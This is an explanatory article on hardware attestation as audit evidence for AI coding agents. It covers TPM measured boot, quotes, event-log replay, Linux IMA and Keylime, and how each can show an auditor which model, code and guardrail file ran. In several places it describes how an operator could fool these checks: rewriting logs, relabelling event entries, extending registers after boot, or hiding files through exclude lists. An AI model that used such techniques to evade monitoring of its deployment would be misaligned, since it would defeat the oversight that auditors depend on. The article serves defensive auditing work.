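# Hardware attestation for AI agents: TPM measured boot compared with trusted execution environments

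## What problem does hardware attestation solve for an auditor of an AI agent?

Hardware attestation lets a computer give a remote party evidence of the software it has loaded. The computer takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the fingerprints with a key that its hardware protects. The remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Servers offer two main kinds of attestation. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, often a chip on the mainboard or part of the processor, that stores fingerprints of what the machine loaded as it started and signs statements about them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates from the rest of the system, and the platform signs a report about the software in that area. Researchers now propose both as evidence about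 AI agents, programs built on a language model that plan, call tools and act over many steps with little supervision.

A hardware attestation is a signed measurement. Auditors may know the word "attestation" in a much broader sense, as an organisation's assurance about a system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also lists attestations of this kind, which document the approved use of an AI model or support its annual review.

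### Why the agent's logs are not enough

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, a program that reads, edits and runs code for developers. The company tells its auditor that the agent runs one named container image (the agent program packaged with the libraries it needs), one named language model, and one guardrail file, which lists the tools the agent may call and the commands it must refuse. The auditor wants to know whether this is true of the machines that serve customers.

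*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, and asks deployers to protect those logs against tampering. But the software that writes the logs is the same software the auditor needs to check. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that a log could be complete and correctly signed even if the company had quietly swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. The signature ties the log to a key that the agent's software holds, but it does not identify that software. Sokolov compares such a log to one that an aircraft's crew writes themselves, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder, which a manufacturer seals and an outside investigator opens.

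Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, turn this worry into a scale from 0 to 3, according to who could have altered a record without detection:

- Grade 0 is the agent's own account of what it did.
- Grade 1 is a log that the provider keeps. The agent cannot rewrite it, but the operator can.
- Grade 2 is a log whose cryptographic summary the provider has lodged with an outside witness, so that later changes show.
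- Grade 3 is a record produced inside attested execution, which also makes it detectable if the provider invents entries before lodging them.

They then calculate what different kinds of audit would catch. An auditor who reads only the provider's logs has no chance of catching an operator who rewrote them, even if a regulator appointed the auditor and however independent that auditor is. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real audits, but the assumption behind it is hard to dispute. A less expected result is that attested execution (grade 3) caught nothing that a witnessed log missed among the four kinds of fault they first considered. It made a difference only once they added a provider that fabricates records from the start. A witnessed log is therefore enough for an auditor who worries only about later edits, but not for one who doubts the company's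 account of its own system. Even then, as Ghanem and Al-Bander stress, attestation establishes which code and configuration ran, not whether they behaved correctly.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but does not require that tampering with the logs be detectable. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the duties for one large group of those systems until 2 December 2027.

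An auditor could test the agent from outside instead of relying on the company's records, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software-only method that reliably exposes a determined provider who substitutes a cheaper model, partly because a provider can send just a fraction of requests to the substitute. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran six existing tests on an honest service that offered one model in nine legitimate configurations. Every test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration, and three did so in every audit when the provider had only switched off the model's reasoning mode. The new method in *CertClaim* improves on these tests by comparing the service with every configuration the provider may use. Across eight claimed models, it scored above 0.99 on average, while the existing methods stayed below 0.77, on a scale where 1 means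 perfect separation of honest services from substitutes and 0.5 means guessing.

That is a strong result for identifying which model is answering, but it does not cover the container image or the guardrail file, and it depends on a trustworthy sample of the real model's behaviour. For a closed model, that sample comes from the maker's own service, which is little help when the maker is the company under audit. Lu and colleagues set TEEs aside because ordinary users cannot make a provider cooperate, but an auditor often can when a contract or statute supports the request.

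Installing more monitoring software on the machine does not help either. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) note in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that anyone who controls a layer beneath the monitor, such as the hypervisor that runs a cloud customer's virtual machine, can bypass it. The evidence has to come from a source the company's administrators cannot alter.

### Hashes, signatures, nonces and roots of trust

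A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the machine uses it because a malicious program that is already running could interfere with its own measurement.

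A hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether the file is any good. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it can be traced to something like an audit or published code. An auditor who has never examined the guardrail file therefore learns little from an unchanged hash.

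Digital signatures show where a measurement came from. The device signs the measurement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine device. If the private key leaks, anyone who has it can sign false measurements that pass the same check.

A signed statement can also be stale. The company could save a good statement on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send the auditor Monday's statement on Wednesday. To prevent this, the auditor's side sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that the device must include in what it signs. A statement with the right nonce must have been signed after the challenge, but *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), warns that the device may have collected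 the measurements long before it signed them. For example, a server that started in March can answer a challenge in June with March's measurements and a valid signature. As alternatives to nonces, *RFC 9334* describes signed timestamps and identifiers that a third party hands out at intervals. Timestamps need a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs do not contain.

Each measurement also depends on the component that took it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, which then measures the operating system's kernel. A tampered bootloader could misreport the kernel, but the read-only code would already have recorded the tampered bootloader. Nothing measures the read-only code itself, so the auditor has to take the manufacturer's word that it behaves correctly. Such a component is called a root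 of trust. Attestation therefore moves the auditor's trust from the company to the hardware vendor, as Sokolov concedes. This is an improvement for most audits, because the vendor has less reason to deceive the auditor about a customer's coding agent.

### Who does what

The IETF calls its architecture RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS. It assigns the work to roles, of which five matter here.

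| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The company's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, for instance with a certificate for its key | The maker of the TPM, processor or GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Firmware and operating-system vendors; for the agent's own files, the company |
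| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the endorsements, the reference values and a policy, and issues a result | A service run by the auditor, the company or a third party |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The auditor |

The architecture lets one organisation hold several roles, so an auditor should check which ones the company holds. Only the company knows the correct hash of a private container image, so it is likely to supply that reference value. If it also runs the verifier, the auditor is still relying on the company's word, despite the cryptography.

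The route the evidence takes matters for the same reason. In Birkholz and colleagues' passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. The background-check model suits an auditor better because the auditor can pick the verifier and keep the raw evidence.

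An attester can have several parts. *Attestation Security*, from the documentation of Keylime, an open-source verifier for TPM evidence, distinguishes the environment that measures from the environment that certifies. On a TPM machine, the firmware and the operating system take measurements and send them to the TPM, which stores and signs them without inspecting the machine. In some TEEs, the same hardware both measures and certifies. A machine can also contain several attesters, such as a processor and a GPU that each sign evidence about themselves, and the verifier then has to appraise them all.

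### Secure boot blocks, measured boot records

Secure boot is one of two startup protections that people often confuse. It is a feature of UEFI, the standard firmware interface of modern PCs and servers. Before each program runs during startup, the firmware checks it against lists of forbidden and permitted signers and hashes, and refuses to run anything forbidden or unknown. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes it as "an active, local device enforcement mechanism". Someone at the machine can query its settings, but secure boot cannot by itself prove them to an outsider.

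Measured boot records what a machine starts but doesn't block anything. Each component hashes the next one, stores the hash in the TPM's registers and then starts it, whether or not it is approved. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) calls the TPM "an observer by design", which means some other party has to query it and decide what to do. An auditor needs this record because a machine that silently blocked every bad program last year would have left nothing to check.

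Measured boot can catch a known attack that secure boot often misses, in which an intruder replaces the bootloader with an older version that has a security hole. The old version still carries a valid vendor signature, so secure boot lets it run unless somebody has added it to the forbidden list. Vendors hesitate to revoke signing keys because that would stop many machines from starting. Measured boot records the old version's hash, and a verifier whose reference values cover only current bootloaders will reject it. For this reason, Keylime recommends checking the hashes rather than relying on secure boot.

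A machine's own status message is a poor substitute for hardware attestation. BlackLotus, malware that attacked Windows machines through a bootloader flaw, left them displaying secure boot as active and enforcing even though the later stages of startup had lost access to its lists of allowed and blocked software. The NSA also says that people often wrongly assume a machine with TPM attestation must have secure boot switched on. The TPM records the secure boot settings in one register, but an attestation service can work without checking it.

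### Two hosts and eight claims

Suppose the company runs its coding agent on two kinds of machine. Host A is a physical server in the company's data centre. It has a TPM, and its Linux kernel uses the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) to log the files it measures after startup. Host B is rented from a cloud provider and is a confidential VM, which is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. Its GPU has a confidential mode that extends the TEE's protection to the model's weights and working data while they are in GPU memory.

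*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, states that TEE attestation proves that an agent is running specific, unmodified code, and that TPM attestation records the host's boot sequence and runtime configuration. An auditor needs a finer distinction because the company's statement about its agent contains several claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

| Claim | What the auditor wants to establish |
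|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | The evidence comes from a real device by the stated maker, in the machine that serves customers |
| Boot chain | The firmware, bootloader and kernel are the expected versions |
| Agent code | The running container image is the one the company named |
| Model | The loaded weights are those of the named model, with no cheaper or altered substitute |
| Guardrail configuration | The guardrail file in force is the one the company showed the auditor |
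| No later tampering | Nobody has changed the software or its settings since the measurement |
| Protection from the host operator | The people who administer the physical machine cannot read or alter the agent's memory |
| Link to a particular output | A given piece of code that the agent wrote came from this software on this machine |

The company whose statement the auditor is checking operates Host A itself. The cloud provider operates Host B, but the company chooses what runs inside the protected virtual machine. Forough and colleagues survey TEEs mainly as a defence against privileged outsiders such as a compromised cloud operator, and three of their nine security goals concern keeping inputs, models and memory secret. The auditor instead suspects the tenant, which on Host B is the company.

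## How does a TPM record the boot, and what does its signed quote prove?

A TPM cannot inspect the machine it is in, so everything it records about the boot comes from software running on that machine. In *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, Garrett asks which software should report the boot to the TPM. The operating system could, but it is the software in doubt, so the reports have to start with the first code the machine runs.

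### From power-on to the kernel

When Host A powers on, its processor starts running code from a fixed location. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Part 1* calls this code the core root of trust for measurement. It has sole control of the machine at that moment, so no other program can interfere with its measurements. It hashes the rest of the UEFI firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and passes control to the firmware. The firmware does the same for any drivers on add-in cards and then for the bootloader. The bootloader, often GRUB on a Linux server, hashes the kernel, the kernel's command line and the initial RAM disk, a small temporary file system the kernel needs during startup.

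The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires the firmware to copy a bootloader into memory, hash it, adjust the memory addresses inside it and only then start it. Hashing before the adjustment gives the same result wherever in memory the bootloader is loaded.

The TPM receives a 32-byte hash of each program, even a kernel of many megabytes, rather than the program itself. The TPM is often a small chip on a slow connection, so the specification advises firmware to do the hashing on the main processor.

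Shortly before it starts the bootloader, the firmware adds a marker called a separator to each register it uses, to show where its own preparations ended. The separator is normally the hash of four zero bytes. If the firmware could not take one of its early measurements, it must record the hash of a different value instead, so that an incomplete record cannot be mistaken for a complete one.

The specification also allows manufacturers to let a machine's owner switch measurement off. The firmware must then hide the TPM from the operating system, but it must still put the separator into the registers. Otherwise, software that later gained access to the TPM could fill the empty registers with the hashes of an approved boot. A company that disables measured boot should therefore be unable to fake an approved boot, and an auditor will notice that it has no usable evidence.

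### How a register accumulates measurements

A TPM has little memory, and a boot can involve dozens of measurements. The TPM copes by folding each new measurement into a platform configuration register (PCR), which holds a single hash. This operation is called extending the register:

**PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)**

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. With SHA-256, the TPM joins the register's 32 old bytes to 32 new ones and hashes them into 32 bytes, so the register never grows.

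As a toy example, suppose a machine has one register, which starts at 0, and three boot events: firmware with measurement 12, a bootloader with measurement 47 and a kernel with measurement 85. For each event, a simple function standing in for SHA-256 multiplies the register's old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| Boot sequence | After event 1 | After event 2 | Final value |
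|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), bootloader (47), kernel (85) | 12 | 83 | 34 |
| Firmware (12), kernel (85), bootloader (47) | 12 | 21 | 10 |
| Firmware (12), tampered bootloader (60), kernel (85) | 12 | 96 | 73 |

The first two sequences contain the same measurements in different orders, so they end in different values. An auditor needs the final value to depend on order because a program that ran early could have altered anything that ran after it. An unapproved disk utility is a much bigger worry if it ran before the bootloader than if it ran afterwards.

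In the third sequence, an intruder has replaced the bootloader and wants the register to read 34 again. This is easy with the toy function, because extending the register with 15 turns 73 into 34. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that would produce a chosen value. Extending the register with the good bootloader's hash doesn't help either, because the bad bootloader's hash is already part of the current value.

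The intruder also can't erase the register. The TPM has no command for writing a chosen value into a PCR, and only a reset of the whole machine clears PCRs 0 to 15. That reset also returns control to the manufacturer's first code, which starts measuring again. Ordinary software can reset PCRs 16 and 23, which the specification reserves for debugging and applications, so those two are unsuitable for a boot record.

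Host A's measurements go into several registers, which makes it easier to see which part of the machine has changed.

| PCR | Usual contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code from the machine's manufacturer |
| 1 | Firmware settings, boot order and processor microcode updates |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from add-in cards |
| 3 | Settings for those drivers and programs |
| 4 | The bootloader and attempts to boot |
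| 5 | Bootloader settings and the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | Secure boot policy |
| 8 | With GRUB, its commands and the kernel command line |
| 9 | With GRUB, the files it reads, including the kernel and initial RAM disk |
| 10 | Files that Linux's IMA measures after the kernel starts |

The firmware specification defines PCRs 0 to 7 and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 essay by the security engineer Ryan Hurst on Unmitigated Risk, notes that newer Linux distributions spread their measurements across PCRs 8, 9, 11 and 12, depending on how they boot. An auditor who wants to know which kernel Host A started has to find out where Host A's distribution records it.

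Manufacturers may let the owner choose which optional settings the firmware measures into PCR 1, so one server can record more settings than a similar one. The firmware must also measure the list of choices, so switching an item off changes PCR 1's value. It must leave out serial numbers and other details unique to one machine, because otherwise no two servers in a fleet could match.

### Static and dynamic roots of trust

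The chain on Host A starts once, at reset, from what the Trusted Computing Group calls a static root of trust for measurement. Some processors can also start a new chain while the machine is running. When software asks to launch a new piece of code this way, the processor protects the memory that holds the code, measures it and then runs it. The processor then serves as a dynamic root of trust, doing the job that the first firmware code did at power-on. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, part of an open-source UEFI project's documentation, assigns these measurements to PCRs 17 to 22.

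A dynamic launch can return a machine from an unknown state to a known one without a reboot. It also gives the verifier a shorter list to check, because the chain begins at the launch and leaves out the drivers that ran at startup. However, PCRs 17 to 22 contain no record of what the machine did before the launch. An auditor who receives a quote should check which set of registers it covers, because the two sets record different events. Host A uses only the static chain.

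### The fields of a quote

The verifier requests evidence from Host A by sending a nonce and a list of the registers it wants. A program on Host A passes both to the TPM, which returns a signed structure called a quote. Two programmers' references, Docs.rs' *TPMS_ATTEST* and iPXE's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO Struct Reference*, list most of the quote's fields.

| Field | What it holds | What the verifier does with it |
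|---|---|---|
| Header | Four fixed bytes, the last three of which spell "TCG" | Confirms that the TPM composed the message itself |
| Type | A code for the kind of statement | Confirms that this is a quote, not a statement about a key, for example |
| Signer | An identifier for the signing key | Matches it with the key it enrolled |
| Extra data | The challenger's nonce | Confirms that the TPM signed after the challenge |
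| Clock | Milliseconds for which the TPM has had power | Puts quotes from one TPM in order |
| Reset and restart counts | How often the TPM has started afresh or resumed from a saved state | Detects reboots between quotes |
| Safe flag | Whether the clock might repeat values it has already reported | Decides whether to rely on the clock |
| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Looks for versions with known flaws |
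| PCR selection | The registers covered, and the hash function | Confirms that nothing it asked for is missing |
| PCR digest | One hash over all the selected registers | Compares it with the event log |

The signature covers all of these fields, so nobody can attach Monday's register values to Wednesday's nonce.

The verifier has to check which PCRs a quote covers, because the program that requests the quote runs on Host A, under the company's control, and can select any of them. A quote over only PCRs 0 to 3 has a valid signature but contains no evidence about the bootloader or kernel, so the verifier has to reject it as incomplete.

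The clock counts powered time and does not give the date. The counters are more useful to an auditor who collects quotes regularly. If they have not changed since a quote in March, Host A has not rebooted, and its boot registers still describe the same startup. If the reset count instead rose from 41 on Monday to 43 on Friday, the machine started twice in between, and Friday's registers describe only the second start. The company could have run different software after the first start, and the auditor has no evidence about it unless somebody took a quote at the time.

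### Tying the signature to a genuine TPM

Anyone can create a signing key in software and sign a fake quote, so the verifier needs to know that the key belongs to a real TPM. Each TPM has an endorsement key, which it derives from a secret seed, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half of that key.

The endorsement key normally doesn't sign quotes. It is unique to one TPM, so anyone who collected its signatures could link all of a machine's activities, and the standard's designers wanted to prevent that. It usually only decrypts, and the TPM creates a separate attestation key for signing. This leaves the verifier with two public keys and no signature from one vouching for the other. The Trusted Computing Group's solution is an encrypted challenge:

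1. Software on Host A asks the TPM to create an attestation key. The private half stays inside the TPM.
2. The software sends the endorsement key's certificate and the attestation key's public half to an enrolment service, which the standard calls an attestation certificate authority.
3. The service checks the certificate and the attestation key's properties. It then encrypts a random secret with the endorsement key and ties the encrypted package to an identifier of the attestation key.
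4. The TPM decrypts the package, but it releases the secret only if a key with that exact identifier is present in the same TPM.
5. Host A sends the secret back, and the service issues a certificate for the attestation key.

Step 4 would fail if the company tried to enrol a key it had made in ordinary software, because no TPM would hold that key. It would also fail if the company misdescribed the key's properties, because the identifier depends on them. But the exchange is evidence only for the party that runs it. If the company ran the enrolment service, it could certify any key it liked, so the auditor should run the service or choose who does.

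The service must check that the attestation key is "restricted". Under the standard, a restricted key can sign an outside message only if the TPM has hashed the message itself and found that it does not begin with the four header bytes. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) describes the rule as stricter, saying that such a key can sign only quotes. The company therefore cannot write a false quote and have the TPM sign it. But it can get a signature on a message that differs from a quote only in its header, and a verifier that does not check the header could accept it.

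These keys identify a TPM, but the auditor needs to identify the server that contains it. According to Keylime, the endorsement certificate contains nothing about that machine. The company could therefore keep one clean server to answer challenges on behalf of Host A. The Trusted Computing Group's remedy is a platform certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches that a particular machine contains a particular TPM and a trustworthy connection between that TPM and the code that takes the first measurement. Garrett rated industry support for these certificates as poor. Some manufacturers instead issue device identity certificates that include a serial number. If neither certificate is available, an auditor can read the endorsement keys on a site visit and record which key belongs to which server.

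A quote can be trusted only if nobody can work out the TPM's private keys from its public ones, which a large quantum computer could do for the key types in common use. Version 185 of the TPM standard, the latest listed in the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, adds quantum-resistant algorithms for both endorsement and attestation keys. The group expects the industry's full migration to take some time (*New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026).

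### Replaying the event log

A quote contains a single hash of all the registers, which doesn't by itself show which bootloader ran. The details are in the event log, a file to which the firmware and bootloader add an entry for each measurement. The TPM neither stores nor signs this log, and anyone with administrator rights on Host A can edit the copy that goes to the verifier. The verifier uses the quote to check whether the log has been edited.

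The verifier first checks the quote's signature, header, nonce and PCR selection. It then starts with a blank copy of each register and goes through the log, extending the right copy with each entry's hash, as the TPM did during the boot. Finally, it hashes the selected copies together and compares the result with the PCR digest in the quote. The two will differ if the company has deleted, inserted or changed a measurement, or swapped two in the same register. If they match, the verifier can compare individual entries with its reference values, although [getting good reference values is often difficult].

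A machine that hasn't been tampered with can also fail this test. The firmware may take a few more measurements after the operating system has fetched its copy of the log, and it stores them in a second table. A verifier that receives only the main log will then compute the wrong result.

A successful replay does not vouch for everything in the log, because the TPM received only the hashes.

| Part of a log entry | What happens if someone alters it |
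|---|---|
| Register number | Replay fails, because the hash goes into the wrong register |
| Hash | Replay fails, if the quote covers that register and hash function |
| Event type | Replay still succeeds |
| Event data, where the hash is a hash of that data | Replay succeeds, but the verifier can hash the data and see the mismatch |
| Event data that only describes the measured code | Replay still succeeds |

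A verifier can check some event data by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash in the log entry. The separator's data, for example, is four zero bytes, whose SHA-256 hash begins df3f6198. The same check works for the text labels of certain firmware actions and for the version of the first measuring code.

The entry for a bootloader is different because its hash comes from the program, while its data gives details such as the disk path from which the firmware loaded it. Suppose Host A started an old bootloader with a security hole. The company could change the path in the log to one that suggests the current version, leave the hash alone and pass the replay. A verifier that checks the hash will still catch this, but a person skimming the descriptions won't. Unmitigated Risk likewise warns that a verifier that skips certain event types as harmless could miss an important measurement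 that someone has relabelled.

Some log entries are only informative, and the firmware never extends a register with them. Someone editing the log can usually add or remove these entries without affecting the replay. An exception occurs on machines where hardware measures the first firmware code. PCR 0 starts at 4 instead of 0 on these machines, and the verifier gets this starting value from an informative entry. Falsifying that entry only makes the replay fail.

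False additions to the log are harder to detect because, as Keylime points out, the TPM does not check which program sends it a measurement. An administrator on Host A could extend PCR 4 a week after startup with the hash of an approved bootloader that never ran, add a matching line to the log, and the replay would succeed. But the log would still contain the original bootloader's entry, and the added startup event would be out of place because it appears after the startup sequence has ended. A verifier should therefore examine every entry and its position, not just search the log for an approved hash.

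### What a valid quote establishes

Suppose every check has succeeded. The auditor can then state the following about Host A's evidence:

> A genuine TPM held these values in these registers after the verifier issued this nonce. The values are consistent with this ordered list of hashes, which software sent to the TPM after the registers were last reset.

This statement doesn't mention firmware, a bootloader or a kernel, so the auditor has to infer which versions Host A started by reasoning upwards from the first measurement. If the manufacturer's first code recorded its measurement accurately, the firmware hash is the hash of the firmware that ran. If that hash belongs to a release that measures the bootloader properly, the bootloader's hash is reliable too, and the same argument extends to the kernel. If the auditor cannot vouch for one of these programs, they cannot rely on the hashes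 recorded by it or by any program that started after it.

The conclusion also applies only to startup. Host A loads the agent's container image, model weights and guardrail file later, so the boot registers contain nothing about them.

A quote is trustworthy only if the first code to run at boot is trustworthy, which the quote cannot verify. The Trusted Computing Group requires three roots of trust, for measurement, storage and reporting. The TPM provides storage and reporting, but measurement begins outside it, with the processor and the manufacturer's first code. If an attacker replaced that code, it could send the TPM the hashes of approved firmware while running something else. The TPM would extend its registers as usual, the log would replay correctly and the signature would be valid. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation*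 (2024) treats all later evidence as suspect if the root of trust for measurement is untrustworthy.

The firmware specification requires that only a process under the manufacturer's control can change the first code that runs at boot. According to Garrett, on machines with Intel's Boot Guard, a separate management processor reports that code to the TPM. This can reveal that the first code was replaced, but it makes the management processor the new root of trust.

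## What does the Linux integrity log add after boot, and what does it leave out?

Host A's boot registers describe the machine only up to the start of its kernel, and the coding agent loads later. Linux can continue the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs use them and extends a TPM register with the results. How much this helps an auditor depends on which files the company has configured IMA to measure.

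### From a file to PCR 10

IMA follows a policy, a list of rules that select files by properties such as owner, filesystem and the type of access requested. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the kernel compares each access with these rules. When a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents, appends a line to the IMA log and extends a register, usually PCR 10.

The log begins with the boot aggregate, a hash of PCRs 0 to 9. A verifier can calculate the same value from those registers, which ties the log to a particular boot. The kernel writes the rest of the log, so a verifier should rely on it only after checking the kernel's hash in the boot record.

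In a sample log from Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, the line after the boot aggregate describes systemd, the program that starts most other software on many Linux systems. With its hashes shortened, the line is:

`10 3d1452eb… ima-ng sha1:a212d835… /usr/lib/systemd/systemd`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10 | The register that IMA extended |
| 3d1452eb… | A hash of this line's contents, for replaying the log |
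| ima-ng | The format of the line |
| sha1:a212d835… | The hash of the file's contents |
| /usr/lib/systemd/systemd | The file's path |

The sample uses SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an auditor should ask for SHA-256, which newer systems can use.

The line's hash covers the path, so editing the path in the log later makes the replay fail. But anyone with enough access can rename a file before running it, so the IMA documentation treats the name as a hint about which approved hash to look up.

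The IMA log keeps growing for as long as the machine runs, so a verifier needs to check it in instalments. Suppose the verifier has checked 781 lines and saved the resulting value of PCR 10. It later sends a new nonce and receives a quote along with lines 782 to 786. It extends the saved value with one new line at a time, and the result matches the quote after line 785. Host A must have added line 786 between signing the quote and reading the log, so the verifier leaves that line for the next round. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* recommends this method and warns against treating extra lines as a failure. If the values never match, the log is missing a line or contains an altered one. After a reboot, the verifier must start again from the first line.

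### Keylime's repeated checks

Keylime automates this process with a small program installed on each machine. The program is called an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents. In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), this program answers each challenge from Keylime's verifier with a quote, the boot log and the IMA log.

The verifier then compares the log with a runtime policy, mainly an allowlist of file paths and their permitted hashes. One unlisted file is enough to fail the machine. In Keylime's demonstration, a user writes a new script and runs it as root, the Linux administrator account. The verifier counts 781 good lines and one unlisted file, marks the machine as failed and stops requesting quotes. The IMA log keeps growing after that, but a reboot erases it. If Host A failed on Tuesday and rebooted before anyone re-enrolled it, the auditor would have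 no evidence for the time in between.

These checks are fast enough to run often. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected an unlisted script in under a second. In the same experiment, building the Linux kernel was not noticeably slower while IMA measured every program that ran and every file that root read. Peters and Almasi (2021) reported that IBM's cloud used Keylime to check each server's boot before any customer's software could run on it, and repeated the challenges during normal operation.

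Auditors usually review a system long after the period in question. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a way to store the evidence from each check so that somebody can replay it later. An auditor could then test evidence from March in June, even against a stricter policy than the one in force in March.

Keylime can also reject a machine that nobody has tampered with. A 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, as summarised in *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), found that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms. It also identified five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection, and generating policies dynamically reduced both problems. *PRA-TLS* gives no false alarm rate. A rate from one deployment would be hard to apply to Host A, because it depends on how often the server updates itself and how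 quickly somebody updates the allowlist. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) still listed policy generation and system updates among the obstacles to practical use.

Keylime can check file signatures instead of hashes, so a signed update passes without a new allowlist entry. However, an old version of a program still has a valid signature, as an old bootloader does under secure boot. An auditor who wants to know whether Host A runs the current version still needs the hashes.

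### Measurement records, appraisal blocks

Appraisal, a separate IMA feature, can stop a program from using a file. The kernel compares the file with a hash or signature stored alongside it and denies access if they don't match. Appraisal needs neither a TPM nor a verifier, and by itself it gives an outsider no evidence.

It also offers limited protection against the company. If the policy allows writing, the kernel updates the stored hash when the file changes, so an administrator could edit the guardrail file and the new version would pass. Signatures are stricter because the private key can stay off the machine, and any edit then invalidates the signature. But if the company holds that key, it can sign the new version. Measurement would at least record both versions in the log, if the policy covers the file.

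The company also chooses that policy. Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* says that with secure boot on, the kernel accepts only signed IMA policies, but that customers can sign policies with their own key. The auditor therefore needs evidence of the policy. Without it, a file's absence from the log could mean either that nobody used the file or that IMA was not measuring it.

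### What escapes the log on Host A

Keylime's sample policy, which its documentation presents as a demonstration, would miss most of what an auditor wants to know about the coding agent.

| Item on Host A | What the sample policy records |
|---|---|
| A program started from the server's own disk | Its hash, on first use |
| A shared library | Its hash, on first use |
| A kernel module that root loads | Its hash, on first use |
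| Programs in the agent's container, if it uses an overlay filesystem | Nothing, because the policy skips these filesystems |
| The guardrail file and model weights | Nothing, because programs read them as data |
| A Python script passed to the interpreter | The interpreter's hash only |
| A file in a temporary filesystem held in memory | Nothing, because the policy skips these filesystems |
| Code that a Python process fetches or generates in memory | Nothing, because there is no file to hash |

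An overlay filesystem, commonly used by container software, presents several layers of files as one directory tree. The sample policy has a rule that excludes overlay filesystems from the log because, according to a comment in the policy, container users almost always want to ignore them. On Host A, this rule would keep the agent program out of the log. The company could delete the rule, but the log would then also list files from any other containers on the server, perhaps including other customers' software. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built on IMA and Keylime that lets a tenant see only the measurements of its own container and that container's dependencies.

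Adding a rule for files that programs read would put the guardrail file in the log, but the auditor still could not tell which version is in force. IMA normally records each hash only once per boot, so if the log contains a strict guardrail file and a looser one, the company may have switched back to either without adding a new line. The Keylime project also warns that the log cannot guarantee a file's current state.

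An approved hash in the log doesn't prove that the approved program ran, either. An administrator can add false lines to the IMA log, as they can to the boot log, but false lines are harder to spot in the IMA log because new lines are normal at any time. Removing a genuine line would still break the replay. The log is therefore better evidence that Host A loaded nothing unapproved, among the files the policy covers, than that it loaded the right agent.

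A coding agent also makes the allowlist harder to maintain. Suppose the agent compiles a program for a customer and runs it on Host A. If IMA measures that program, its hash won't be on the allowlist, and Keylime will fail the machine even though the agent did its job. The company could add the agent's working directory to Keylime's exclude list, but the verifier would then ignore any other program placed there too. An auditor should therefore read the exclude list as carefully as the allowlist. Running the agent's programs on a separate machine would let the company keep stricter rules on Host A.

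IMA records a violation when a program reads a file that another program has open for writing, because the contents may change while the kernel is hashing them. It also records a violation when a program opens a measured file for writing while another program is still reading it. In both cases, the verifier can tell from the log that the recorded hash may not match what the program read.

### The maintainers' reply

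Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign raised several of these gaps on the linux-integrity mailing list in February 2025, after experiments with Keylime. Wang asked about files moved to another directory, old versions that return after an update, and scripts run through an interpreter.

Roberto Sassu replied that IMA does not guarantee a file's path, because the data a process reads could corrupt it regardless of where that data came from. That is reasonable for IMA, but Keylime's exclude lists work by path, so a verifier that ignores a directory can miss a file whose only log entry has a path in that directory. Sassu accepted that IMA still needed a good way to detect a rollback to outdated software. Sassu also pointed out that temporary in-memory filesystems start empty and the running system fills them, so they are more a problem of run-time integrity than of load-time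 integrity.

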